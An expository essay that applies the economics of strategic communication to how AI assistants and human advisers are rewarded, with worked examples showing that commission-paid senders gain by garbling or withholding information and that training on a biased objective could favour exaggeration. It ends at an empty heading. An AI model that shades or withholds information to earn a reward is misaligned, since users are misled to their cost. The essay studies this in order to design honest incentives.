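# How to reward an adviser or AI assistant so that full disclosure is its best policy

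## Why an adviser may gain by saying less than it knows

Strategic communication is a field of economics that studies what happens when one party has the information, another makes the decision, and the two want different things. A broker knows which funds suit a client, a surgeon knows how an operation is likely to go, and an AI shopping assistant may know that a cheaper product would do. The decision-maker has to rely on what the adviser chooses to share. If the adviser's reward depends on something other than how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, the adviser can gain by omitting information or making it vague, often without saying anything false. The design problem is to choose a reward, or a training objective for an AI assistant, that makes sharing everything relevant the best choice for both the adviser and the decision-maker.

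Most of the theory concerns human advisers and sellers, but AI assistants are now acquiring commercial stakes too. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes Google placing ads around the AI Overviews in its search results, Microsoft extending its ad products into Copilot, and OpenAI building a checkout into ChatGPT. The major deployments still label ads clearly and keep them separate from the answer, but researchers in auction design have already proposed auctions for single tokens of a reply and for sponsored summaries.

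### The model

In the standard model, an *assistant* (also called the adviser or sender) has information, and a *person* (the user, client, patient or receiver) makes a decision. The *state*, written ω, is the set of facts that matter to her decision but that she does not know, such as whether a drug will work for her. She and the assistant start with the same *prior*, which assigns a probability μ₀(ω) to each possible state.

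The assistant follows a *disclosure policy* π(m|ω), which gives the probability of sending message m when the state is ω. On receiving m, the person revises her prior by Bayes's rule into a *posterior*:

μ(ω|m) = π(m|ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(m|ω′) μ₀(ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

She then takes the action a that maximizes her expected utility u(a, ω) under that posterior, and the assistant receives its own payoff v(a, ω). The assistant cannot pay her, threaten her or choose for her, so it can influence her action only by influencing her beliefs.

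Bayes's rule puts one limit on that influence. Her posteriors, weighted by how often each message arrives, must average to her prior, so a policy that sometimes makes her more confident must at other times make her less so. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this is the only limit. Any spread of posteriors with that average can be produced by some policy.

### Why more information cannot hurt her

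Suppose a product suits the user with probability 0.3. Buying it is worth +1 to her if it suits her and −1 if it does not, and not buying is worth 0. If she believes it suits her with probability p, her expected gain from buying is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so she buys only when p is at least 0.5. With only her prior of 0.3, she does not buy and gets 0. Under *full disclosure*, where she learns everything relevant that the assistant knows, she buys in exactly the 30 percent of cases where the product suits her, and her expected gain is 0.3.

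Now suppose the assistant says "buy" in every good case and also in one bad case out of seven, chosen at random. It then says "buy" with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and is right three times out of four when it does. She still follows the advice, but her expected gain drops to 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Economists call such a change a *garbling*. It replaces a message with a less informative one that somebody could produce from the original by adding noise or merging cases.

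It follows from the definition that a garbling cannot help her, because she can add the same noise to the full message herself but never has to. Suppose she has the full message and a seven-sided die. Whenever the message is "does not suit", she could roll the die and, if it lands on one, act as if she had heard "buy". That would give her exactly the 0.2 she got from the garbled advice. So full information guarantees her at least 0.2, and she can do better by not rolling the die. The same reasoning covers every decision and every garbling.

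Full disclosure is the best policy for her if she updates correctly, is free to ignore what she hears and keeps the same wants. A person who misreads evidence may do worse with more of it, and so may a person who cannot ignore a message when acting on it would be a mistake. If the message changes what she wants, there is no longer a single utility by which to compare the 0.2 with the 0.3.

### The commission example

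Suppose the assistant gets a commission of c for each sale and has no other interest in the outcome. Full disclosure earns it 0.3c on average. Silence earns it nothing, because the buyer doesn't buy on her prior alone. The one-in-seven garbling earns it 0.4c, more than full disclosure, and the assistant can earn still more by garbling more often.

Suppose the adviser says "buy" whenever the product suits the buyer, which is 30% of cases, and in a fraction x of the other 70%. When she hears "buy", her probability that the product suits her is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x). She follows the advice as long as this is at least 0.5, so x can be as high as 3/7. At x = 3/7, the adviser says "buy" in the 30% of cases where the product suits her and in another 30% where it doesn't.

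| What the assistant tells her | Probability of a sale | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Buy" in every good case and 1/7 of bad ones | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Buy" in every good case and 3/7 of bad ones | 0.6 | 0 |

No policy sells more often than 0.6. Every message that leads to a sale must leave her posterior at 0.5 or above, and her posteriors must average 0.3, so the probability of a sale times 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model lets her buy. If she needed a slight push, the assistant would use a fraction slightly below 3/7.)

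The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run before a judge who thinks the defendant guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts 60 percent of all defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent. She isn't deceived, and neither is the buyer. The buyer knows the assistant's policy and its commission, and she draws the correct conclusion from each message. Following the advice is no worse for her than ignoring it, but the garbling increases sales and leaves her with none of the 0.3 she would have gained from the information.

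Only the "buy" message, which earns the commission, is garbled. When the assistant says "don't buy", the user can be certain that the product doesn't suit her, because the assistant gains nothing by mislabelling a good case. With nothing else at stake, a commission c of one cent leads to the same policy as one of a hundred dollars. If the product had suited 60 percent of users instead of 30, the assistant would have needed no message, since she would have bought on her prior every time.

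An adviser can profit from garbling what it knows even when this produces no additional sales. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2009) models an advertising platform that earns a different profit per click on different ads and decides how much to reveal about each ad's relevance. The user clicks when she expects more value from the ad than from her best alternative, whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so her probability of clicking equals the value she expects. Suppose, for illustration, that two ads are equally likely to appear: one is worth 0.8 to her and earns the platform 0.2 per click, and the other is worth 0.2 to her and earns the platform 1. With honest labels, the platform makes an average of 0.18 per ad shown. If the two ads look alike, she expects 0.5 from either and clicks half the time, and the platform makes 0.30. She clicks as often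 as she would with honest labels, but more of her clicks go to the ad that is worse for her.

Her own gain in that model is half the square of the value she expects. Since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, merging ads can only lower her average gain, here from 0.17 to 0.125. Rayo and Segal call the relevant ad in such a pair the "bait" and the profitable one the "switch". If one ad were both more relevant and more profitable than the other, the platform would have no reason to merge them.

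### Three settings

The figure of 0.6 depends on the assistant's policy being fixed before it sees the state, and on the person knowing that policy. Economists call this *commitment*. Without it the scheme would fail, because the policy requires an assistant that finds the product unsuitable to say "don't buy" four times out of seven, and the assistant would prefer to say "buy" every time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption for cases where somebody sets the rule in advance and others can see it, such as a school's grading policy or a drug trial whose design is publicly registered before the first patient enrols. Rayo and Segal add reputation: a platform that serves a long series of users would lose their trust if it overstated relevance. An AI assistant partly fits the assumption. Training settles much of its behaviour before a user arrives, but few users know how it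 behaves on average. A sender may also be able to commit to only part of what it does. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can then privately run more and show only the results it likes. If the receiver is unsure enough how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would gain from picking among the results, no equilibrium gives the sender the payoff it would get under full commitment.

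In the second setting, *unverifiable talk* (or cheap talk), the assistant learns the state first and can then say anything without penalty. With a flat commission on one product, talking helps neither side. If the word "buy" produced sales, the assistant would use it in every state, so the word would carry no information, and she would be back at 0.3 and not buying. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) states more generally that every equilibrium is uninformative when the sender always wants the same one of two actions.

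Talk conveys more when the two parties' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on such talk, shows that the adviser then in effect reports only which interval the true value lies in. Suppose the right amount for her to spend is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the assistant would like her to spend 0.1 more than that, and each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal. Exact reports would fail because the assistant would overstate the amount and she would know it. The assistant can credibly tell her only whether the right amount is below or above 0.3, and she then spends the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right amount is exactly 0.3, the assistant would like her to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If it wanted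 her to spend at least 0.25 more than the right amount, even this coarse report would not be credible.

The form of the commission also matters. In another example on Wolitzky's slides, a seller earns the same commission on either of two products, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller can then credibly say which product is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because the seller is indifferent between its messages and a slight private preference for one product could change what it says.

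In the third setting, *verifiable evidence*, the assistant can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the everyday example of a furnace salesman who brings out a chart showing that one particular model has the lower lifetime cost. In the commission example, an assistant with proof that the product suits her shows it and makes the sale. An assistant without proof stays silent, and she concludes that the product does not suit her. If silence led her to buy, every assistant with an unsuitable product would stay silent too, and her probability that the product suits her would fall below 0.5, too low for her to buy. She therefore learns whether the product suits her, although the assistant would have preferred to be vague.

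Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, put all three settings into one model with two states, two actions and a sender who earns money only from the "high" action. Applied to the commission example, their results give sales of 0 and a gain to the person of 0 under unverifiable talk. Both are 0.3 when the assistant has evidence it can withhold. Under commitment, sales are 0.6 and the person gains 0. Commitment therefore makes communication more informative if the assistant could otherwise lie, but less informative if it could otherwise only withhold evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than commitment does, so the assistant can't sell more than 0.6 in any setting.

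Fréchette and colleagues also tested the model on 384 New York University undergraduates. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. Receivers earned $2 for guessing its colour, and senders earned $2 whenever the guess was red. Senders announced a policy and could then, in some treatments, privately revise it after seeing the ball. Informativeness was measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. In the treatments where the announced policy applied 80 percent of the time, revisions were, as the model predicts, less informative than announced policies when senders could lie (0.02 against 0.43) and more informative when senders could only withhold information (0.99 against 0.83).

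The theory predicted the levels of informativeness less accurately. Under full commitment, it predicts the same informativeness whether or not senders can lie, but senders who could not lie revealed more. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this difference to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment power. They also cite earlier experiments in which receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and field studies in which restaurant hygiene grades and food labels did not lead to full disclosure. This is a weakness of the evidence setting, where full disclosure depends on the person being suspicious of silence and knowing that the assistant has something to show.

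### The design question

One response is to require the assistant to show its evidence, without changing its interests. The other is to change its payoff v. Which payoffs make full disclosure the assistant's best policy too?

Under commitment, a payoff passes if no garbling gives the assistant a higher expected payoff than full disclosure does. Under unverifiable talk, it passes if there is no state in which the assistant prefers the action the receiver would take if she believed in a different state. The commission fails both tests. Garbling raises the assistant's expected payoff from 0.3c to 0.6c, and in the bad state the assistant earns c from a believed lie but nothing from the truth. Even passing the second test doesn't guarantee communication, since Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the receiver rightly ignores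 them.

A payoff equal to her utility would pass both tests, the first by the argument with the die and the second because she does best in each state when she knows which state it is. But nobody can base an assistant's reward directly on her utility. The reward has to depend on something that somebody can observe, such as a sale, a rating, a forecast that comes true or an outcome she reports later, and each of these can fail to reflect how well she actually did.

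## Testing whether an objective favours disclosure

A payoff rewards secrecy if even one garbling earns the assistant more than full disclosure. There are infinitely many garblings, but under commitment a designer can determine whether a payoff rewards secrecy without checking each one.

### The assistant's payoff at each belief

A message affects the assistant's payoff only by changing what the person believes. So let V(μ) be the assistant's expected payoff when her posterior is μ and she does what is best for her given μ. Full disclosure is the assistant's best policy exactly when every posterior μ satisfies

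V(μ) ≤ Σ μ(ω) V(ω), where the sum runs over all states ω and V(ω) is the assistant's payoff when she is certain of ω.

The right-hand side is what the assistant would earn on average by revealing the state to someone who believes μ.

The test works because, if the inequality holds everywhere, the assistant never loses by revealing the state in place of any other message. If the inequality fails at some belief μ, the assistant can earn more than it would from full disclosure by revealing the state most of the time and occasionally sending a message that leaves her with belief μ.

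In the commission example, p is the customer's probability that the product suits her. The assistant earns nothing if she is certain it doesn't and c if she is certain it does, so the right-hand side is cp. V(p) is 0 when p is below 0.5 and c otherwise. At p = 0.5, the assistant earns c by leaving her uncertain but only 0.5c on average by telling her, so the commission fails the test. The gap is widest at p = 0.5, the posterior that the most profitable garbling produces.

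The test does not depend on the prior. As long as every state is possible, a different prior changes how much the assistant gains by garbling, but not whether it gains. In *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, Kishishita and Tsujita (2026) model a firm that decides how much to reveal about an employee's potential before the employee advises a manager on how ambitious a project should be. They also find that full disclosure is optimal either for every prior or for none. Their model shows that V must include the effect of disclosure on later advice. Even a firm that wants exactly what the manager wants may gain by withholding, because a good assessment makes the employee keener on ambitious projects and therefore less credible about the project itself.

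A payoff passes whenever V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. But a payoff can also pass when V is not convex. Suppose somebody can check whether the product suited the buyer, and if it didn't, the assistant returns its commission and pays a fine of 0.2c. V(p) is still 0 below p = 0.5, but from 0.5 upwards it is cp − 0.2c(1 − p). V is not convex, because it jumps from 0 to 0.4c at p = 0.5, but the payoff passes because V never exceeds cp. The garbling that sold 60 percent of the time now earns 0.3c − 0.06c = 0.24c, compared with 0.3c for full disclosure.

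### How the buyers affect the verdict

A flat commission can make full disclosure the assistant's best policy. Suppose a product's value to a buyer lies between 0 and 1, and buyers differ in the minimum expected value at which they will buy. The assistant cannot see an individual buyer's minimum. If G(m) is the share who buy when they expect a value of m, and the assistant earns c per sale, its expected commission per buyer is V(m) = cG(m). Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal Information Disclosure: A Linear Programming Approach*, shows that when the sender's payoff depends only on the expected state (here, the product's expected value), full disclosure is optimal if and only if V is convex.

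Suppose all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If most buyers are hard to convince, with G(m) = m², silence earns 0.25c and full disclosure earns 0.33c. If most are easy to convince, with G(m) = √m, silence earns 0.71c and full disclosure earns 0.67c. If buyers' cutoffs are spread evenly, so that G(m) = m, every policy earns 0.5c and the assistant has no reason to prefer any of them. A developer who tests a commission on sceptical buyers may therefore get a result that doesn't hold for trusting ones.

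A person's own information also changes V, but the change does not always benefit her. In Kolotilin's main example, a school wants an employer to hire a student, who is good with probability 0.2. The employer gains 1 from hiring a good student and loses 1 from hiring a bad one. The employer first holds an interview, which correctly identifies whether the student is good or bad with probability q. Under full disclosure, the employer hires the student 20 percent of the time.

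At q = 0.7, the school does best with a grade strong enough to get the student hired even after a bad interview. Under this policy, the student gets the job 29 percent of the time and the employer gains 0.11 on average. At q = 0.75, the school does better by inflating the grade so much that it gets the student hired only after a good interview. Hiring rises to 30 percent and the employer's average gain falls to zero. The employer is worse off with the more accurate interview because the school reveals less.

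### Merging two states at a time

With many states, V depends on many probabilities, so it is hard to check everywhere. Kolotilin proves that in a large class of problems it is enough to check pairs of states. For each pair, and each proportion in which a message could mix them, the designer checks whether the assistant would do at least as well by revealing which of the two is true. Full disclosure is optimal if and only if this holds for every pair and every proportion. With ten states, there are 45 pairs to check, each with only one proportion to vary.

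Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, give a geometric reason. They assume that her action is a single number, such as an amount to spend, and that whatever she believes, her expected utility rises to one peak and then falls as the number increases. Suppose a message merges three states and leads her to spend an amount y. The possible beliefs about three states form a triangle. The beliefs that lead her to spend exactly y form a straight line across it, because her expected marginal utility at y must be zero, which is a linear equation in the probabilities. That line ends on the edges of the triangle, where at least one state has probability zero.

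The assistant can therefore replace the message with two messages that each merge at most two states, and she will still spend y. The same step works for messages that merge more than three states. So if any garbling beats full disclosure, one that merges only pairs does too, and the assistant must get a higher payoff from merging at least one of those pairs than from revealing its two states.

In Rayo and Segal's advertising model, suppose two ads are worth x₁ and x₂ to the user, earn the platform w₁ and w₂ per click, and appear in proportions r and 1 − r. Labelling them honestly earns the platform r(1 − r)(w₂ − w₁)(x₂ − x₁) more than merging them under one label. For the bait and switch described earlier, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.12, since honest labels earn 0.18 and merging earns 0.30. The platform has no reason to merge any ads if its profit per click never falls as an ad's value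 to the user rises.

Without the assumption of a single peak, checking pairs can miss a gain from secrecy. Kolotilin and colleagues describe a ruler with three castles, one of them undefended. An attacker can attack any two, wins if the undefended one is among them, and thinks each castle equally likely to be undefended. If the ruler reveals which castle it is, or narrows it down to two, the attacker is certain to win, so checking pairs finds no gain from secrecy. But if the ruler says nothing, the attacker wins only two times in three. The value-function test detects this gain because it also includes the belief that gives each castle a probability of one third.

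### A test on the payoffs themselves

Both tests so far require the designer to work out what the person would do at each belief. *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure* (Catonini and Stepanov, 2023; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2026) gives a condition that uses only the two parties' payoffs. It applies when the person chooses an amount that she can adjust smoothly and has diminishing returns from raising it. Let u′ and u″ be the first and second derivatives of her utility u(a, ω) with respect to her action a, and let v′ be the first derivative of the assistant's payoff. Diminishing returns mean that u″ is negative.

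Suppose a message merges ω₁ and ω₂ with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and that she would choose a higher action in ω₂ than in ω₁. On hearing the message she compromises on an action a* where

q₁ u′(a*, ω₁) + q₂ u′(a*, ω₂) = 0.

At a*, then, she would prefer a lower action if the state is ω₁ and a higher one if it is ω₂, and her probability-weighted marginal utilities in the two states both have absolute value K. If the assistant reveals the state, she lowers her action in ω₁ or raises it in ω₂ until her marginal utility is zero. The two adjustments may differ in size, but each changes her weighted marginal utility by K, so K is the right scale for comparing them.

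A small change da in her action uses up q|u″|da of weighted marginal utility and changes the assistant's expected payoff by qv′da. Dividing one by the other cancels both q and da and leaves v′/|u″|. This ratio is the assistant's gain per unit of her marginal utility used up. If it is at least as large all along the way up in ω₂ as all along the way down in ω₁, the assistant gains at least as much from the increase as it loses from the decrease. Full disclosure is therefore optimal if

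v′(a₁, ω₁) / |u″(a₁, ω₁)| ≤ v′(a₂, ω₂) / |u″(a₂, ω₂)|

whenever a₁ < a₂ and u′(a₁, ω₁) < 0 < u′(a₂, ω₂).

In words, a higher action must benefit the assistant at least as much when the person would welcome the increase as when she would regret it, after adjusting for how far she would move. Catonini and Stepanov call this condition a minimal alignment of interests. It holds if the assistant's payoff equals her utility, but it can also hold even if the assistant wants a higher action than she does in every state.

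They extend the argument from two states to any number, and they do not need her preferred action to rise steadily with the state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also prove a partial converse, that full disclosure is not optimal if, for some pair of states, the inequality is strictly reversed at every pair of actions that meets the requirements. If the inequality holds at some actions and fails at others, neither result applies and the designer has to examine V directly.

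### When sharing output rewards secrecy

One might expect a fixed share of what the person produces to pass easily. Catonini and Stepanov consider a manager who knows how productive a worker's effort will be, and a worker who doesn't. The two split the output in fixed proportions, but the worker alone bears the cost of the effort. If the manager is neutral towards risk, full disclosure is optimal when the worker's coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, is below 1, and it is not optimal when γ is above 1. (When the worker's income rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra dollar to the worker falls by about γ percent.)

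At γ = 2, doubling productivity doubles what a given effort earns but makes each extra dollar worth only a quarter as much to the worker. The worker therefore works less on learning that productivity is high, which is when the manager gains most from effort. Suppose output is productivity times the square root of effort, and productivity is 1 or 8 with equal probability. The worker and manager split output equally, and each unit of effort lowers the worker's utility by one unit.

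| Worker's risk aversion γ | Average output if the manager tells | Average output if the manager is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.13 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.71 |

At γ = 2, a worker puts in an effort of 0.25 after learning that productivity is 8, and 1 after learning that it is 1. A worker who isn't told puts in 0.68 in both cases. Silence raises the manager's average income by almost half, but lowers the worker's expected utility from −1.88 to −2.04.

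Changing the size of the share would not help, because the result is the same for every split. The manager's risk aversion does matter. Full disclosure again fails if the manager's coefficient of risk aversion is above 1 and the worker's is below 1, but it is optimal if both are above 1 and the manager is at least as risk-averse as the worker. Average effort is a poor guide to whether disclosure benefits the manager. Catonini and Stepanov show that disclosure can lower average effort and still benefit the manager, or raise it and harm the manager. The example does not include a payment tied to the worker's utility, which would count the cost of effort and the value of income to the worker.

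### The same bias with and without commitment

The condition holds even for an assistant that always wants somewhat more than the person does, although such a bias might seem to favour secrecy. Suppose the person's loss is (a − ω)² and the assistant's is (a − ω − b)², where b is a constant bias. The ratio v′/|u″| is then ω − a + b. This is below b whenever the person would like to do less and above b whenever she would like to do more, so the condition holds however large b is.

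This is because, after any message, she chooses the average of the states she still considers possible, so her errors average out to zero. The assistant's expected loss is therefore b² plus the variance that remains in her beliefs. Full disclosure removes the variance and leaves b². Withholding information cannot shift her average action towards what the assistant wants, and it makes her action too high in some states and too low in others.

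Without commitment, the same bias prevents full revelation, because if she believed the assistant's exact reports, it would overstate them by b. For the spending example, where all amounts between 0 and 1 are equally likely, Kishishita and Tsujita restate Crawford and Sobel's result that talk can support n distinct messages only if 2bn(n − 1) < 1, and that her expected loss with n messages is 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3. The table gives the most informative outcome for three levels of bias.

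| Bias b | Messages | Her loss | Assistant's loss | Assistant's loss if it could commit to full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1733 | 0.09 |

Both parties lose because the assistant can't commit to exact reports. At b = 0.1, such a commitment would cut the assistant's loss by three quarters and eliminate her loss entirely. The harm from bias also depends on how finely the states are divided. If the right amount could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the same bias would do no harm, because reporting 0.5 when the truth was 0 would raise the assistant's loss from 0.01 to 0.16.

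### A policy the user cannot see

Training fixes an AI assistant's policy in advance, but the commitment result also assumes that users know the policy and would interpret the assistant's messages differently if it changed. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on the payoff with b = 0.1, and users take its figures at face value. An honest assistant has a loss of 0.01. An assistant that adds 0.1 to every figure has no loss, but each user overspends by 0.1. Training would therefore favour exaggeration, even though the payoff passes every test for commitment.

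A user who knew about the extra 0.1 would subtract it, and the assistant would gain nothing by exaggerating. If users only noticed over time that they were overspending and began to subtract 0.1, the assistant could gain by learning to add another 0.1 in the next round of training. Unless users can see the policy and adjust as soon as it changes, a developer should apply the stricter test for unverifiable talk, under which the assistant must never prefer the action the user would take if she believed the state was different.

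Provable messages can partly replace a visible policy. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), the receiver can't see how the sender investigates. If the sender must show exactly what it has learned, it gets the same payoff as under full commitment. The biased assistant would then choose to learn the state and reveal it. But an assistant on commission would choose an investigation that can only return "at least even odds that it suits her" or "doesn't suit her", show the result truthfully and still sell 60 percent of the time.

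Letting the assistant decide which proof to show is less reliable than the commission example suggested. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that the classic full-revelation result needs a receiver who responds to every small improvement in her beliefs, and a consumer choosing among a few products doesn't respond that way. Suppose a product costs 0.6 and is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the consumer. If the assistant proves only that it is worth at least 0.2, she expects it to be worth 0.6 and buys. An assistant whose product is worth 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, because she already buys. Compared with full disclosure, the assistant sells 80 percent of the time instead of 40, and the consumer's average gain falls from 0.08 to zero.

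## Paying the assistant a share of the person's realized utility

Under a *share*, the assistant's pay is proportional to how well the person's decision turns out by her own standard. If the assistant has no other stake in her choice, it can earn more only by helping her choose better, so even a tiny share makes full disclosure its best policy. A share that must also outweigh a commission or compensate the assistant for research is harder to set.

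### Why a share is sufficient

Suppose the assistant's payoff is

v(a, ω) = b u(a, ω) + t(ω), with b > 0.

Here b is the assistant's share of the person's realized utility, not a bias. The term t(ω) is anything else the assistant receives that the person's choice cannot affect, such as a fixed fee or the return on airline stock that it holds whether or not she books a flight.

For any fixed action a, her expected utility at the posterior μ is Σ μ(ω) u(a, ω), which is linear in the probabilities. She takes the best action, so her expected utility U(μ) is the maximum of these linear functions, and a maximum of linear functions is always convex. This is the geometric form of the earlier argument with the die, that whatever she would do after a vague message, she could also do after a more precise one.

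The assistant's expected payoff is V(μ) = bU(μ) + Σ μ(ω) t(ω). U is convex, and it stays convex when multiplied by a positive number and added to a linear function, so V is convex and full disclosure is optimal for every prior. In the shopping example, full disclosure earns the assistant 0.3b. Saying "buy" in one bad case out of seven earns it 0.2b, and the garbling that maximized its commission earns it nothing.

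The assistant strictly prefers disclosure only when the information would change what the person does. If she would take a drug regardless of which of two mechanisms makes it work, the assistant loses nothing by not telling her which one it is.

### Talk without commitment

Paying the assistant a share of the person's utility also passes the stricter test for unverifiable talk, as does a payoff equal to her utility. This holds even if she can't see the assistant's policy and takes its words at face value, conditions under which an assistant with a constant bias would exaggerate.

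If the assistant knows how each action will turn out, its payment need not be proportional to the person's utility. Wolitzky notes that truthful talk is an equilibrium whenever both parties rank the actions the same way in every state. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. The firm thinks she is equally likely to have high or low ability. If her ability is high and she gets the demanding job, she receives 2 and the firm receives 1. If her ability is low and she gets the undemanding job, she receives 1 and the firm receives 3. Any other placement gives both of them nothing. Sally has no reason to lie about her ability, even though the payoffs are not proportional.

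Like every cheap-talk game, this one also has an uninformative equilibrium, in which the firm ignores Sally and gives her the undemanding job, because that job is worth 1.5 to it on average and the demanding one only 0.5. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd for people who share a language, because listeners normally start from the usual meaning of words and then consider whether the speaker has a motive to mislead them. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives formal support for selecting informative equilibria. In its model, which allows only monotonic strategies, repeatedly removing dominated strategies leaves a single equilibrium under a standard regularity condition, and players who keep adjusting to each other converge to it.

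For an AI assistant, the practical risk is a user who doesn't know about the share and discounts honest advice as a sales pitch.

### A share alongside a commission

Suppose the assistant receives a share b of the buyer's utility and a commission c on a sale. If it knows that a product does not suit her, a sale earns it c − b, because she loses 1 and it bears a share b of that loss. It therefore discloses fully when b is at least c. If she gains $100 from a good purchase and loses $100 on a bad one, and the commission is $10, a share of 10 percent is enough.

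A smaller share doesn't improve disclosure in this example. Under commitment, each additional bad sale still earns the assistant c − b, so it still chooses the garbling that leaves her with no gain. The share also adds nothing to the assistant's income, since there is no gain to share. Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump for a lobbyist whose preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed policy the lobby favors. The lobbyist reveals everything if the weight on the socially best policy is above one half and nothing if it is below. They also warn that closer alignment can reduce communication in other cases, because the sender may need less information to sway the receiver.

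More often the assistant knows only a probability p that the product suits her. A sale then earns it b(2p − 1) + c on average, which is positive whenever

p > 1/2 − c/(2b).

With a $10 commission and a 50 percent share, the assistant recommends any product with at least a 40 percent chance of suiting the person. She would refuse a product with a 45 percent chance if she knew the figure, so the assistant recommends it without disclosing the figure. Her expected loss on such a sale is 1 − 2p, which is at most c/b, or $20 here.

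In the table, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. She would gain 0.25 on average if she always knew p.

| Share b | Lowest p the assistant recommends | Largest expected loss on a sale | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2c | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| 5c | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.240 |
| 10c | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.248 |
| 20c | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.249 |

The person's average gain falls short of 0.25 by (c/2b)², so doubling the share b cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size. No finite share eliminates it, because when p is near 0.5 she loses almost nothing from a sale, and even a small commission outweighs the assistant's share of her loss. With several products, the assistant will recommend a worse one only if her expected loss is no more than the extra commission divided by b.

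These figures assume that she follows the advice, which is reasonable because recommended products suit her at least half the time on average. If most products had a p just below one half, she would do better to ignore advice to buy.

They also assume that c stays fixed when b rises. *When Liability is Not Enough* (Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) models firms that pay advisers bonuses for steering customers. When a regulator raises the advisers' liability for unsuitable sales, the firms raise the bonus and the bias stays the same. A designer who controls only the share may therefore fail to improve the ratio c/b.

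Some advisers already have an informal share in how well their clients do. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* lists word of mouth, repeat business and concern for the customer among the influences on brokers, and notes that doctors have an interest in their patients' health. Such a share is hard to measure, and it is weak when a client buys once and never learns whether the advice was good.

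### Measuring her utility

The proof requires a payment based on her utility, but whoever pays the assistant has only some measure of it. Suppose the measure equals her utility plus an error. If the error doesn't depend on her choice, it can be included in t(ω) and does no harm. If it does, it works like a commission. An error that favors one option by e gives the assistant an extra b·e for recommending that option. Dividing by b, as before, gives a largest expected loss of e, which a larger share doesn't reduce.

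Money is the easiest outcome to measure, but an investor's profit isn't her utility. Suppose each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, and an investment will either double her wealth or lose 60 percent of it, with equal probability. On average she would be 20 percent richer, but the gamble is as bad for her as a certain loss of about 11 percent. An assistant paid a share of her profit gains on average if she invests, so it has a reason to play down the possible loss. A payment proportional to the logarithm of her wealth would remove that reason.

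Health measures tend to be incomplete. If a surgeon's pay depends on survival alone, and an operation has side effects that reduce the patient's utility by 0.2 units, the surgeon gains by recommending the operation even when it leaves the patient up to 0.2 units worse off than the alternative. The patient's report can include the side effects. Marking everything two points too low does no harm, and using a wider scale than other patients only changes the size of the share. But a report is misleading if people rate an option higher because they chose it, or if the assistant can influence the rating. A rating the patient gives after seeing the outcome is usually a better measure than an immediate one. If the advice changes what she wants, the designer must also decide whether to measure her utility by her preferences before or after the advice.

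### Delay, luck and risk

Some outcomes take years to appear. If the assistant discounts future income by 7 percent a year, a share paid in ten years is worth only about half its face value today. The delay does no harm if the assistant has no other stake, because half of a positive share is still positive. But if the assistant also earns a commission today, the delay doubles the largest expected loss to the person at which the assistant still gains from a sale. Paying on an early indicator avoids the delay but brings back the problem of measurement.

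If the assistant cares only about its average income, luck does not distort its advice, because good and bad luck cancel out in the average. But the payment must then be linear in the person's utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, give the example of an expert whose reward is proportional to exp(u), where u is the person's utility. Because this reward rises more and more steeply with u, the expert sometimes prefers a risky action to a safe one with a higher expected utility.

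A risk-averse adviser on a linear share has the opposite bias. Suppose one option gives the client 40 units of utility for certain and another gives her 100 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble is better for her because it averages 50. But if the adviser values income by its square root, the safe option is worth √40 ≈ 6.3 to the adviser and the gamble only 5, each multiplied by the square root of the share. The adviser therefore gains by steering her to the safe option.

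Taking a share from each of many clients reduces this bias, because the clients' good and bad luck largely cancels out in the adviser's total income. This works less well for investment advice, where one crash can hit every client at once. Training that maximizes an AI assistant's average reward avoids the problem, since it makes the assistant risk-neutral in that reward.

### Payments that cannot go below zero

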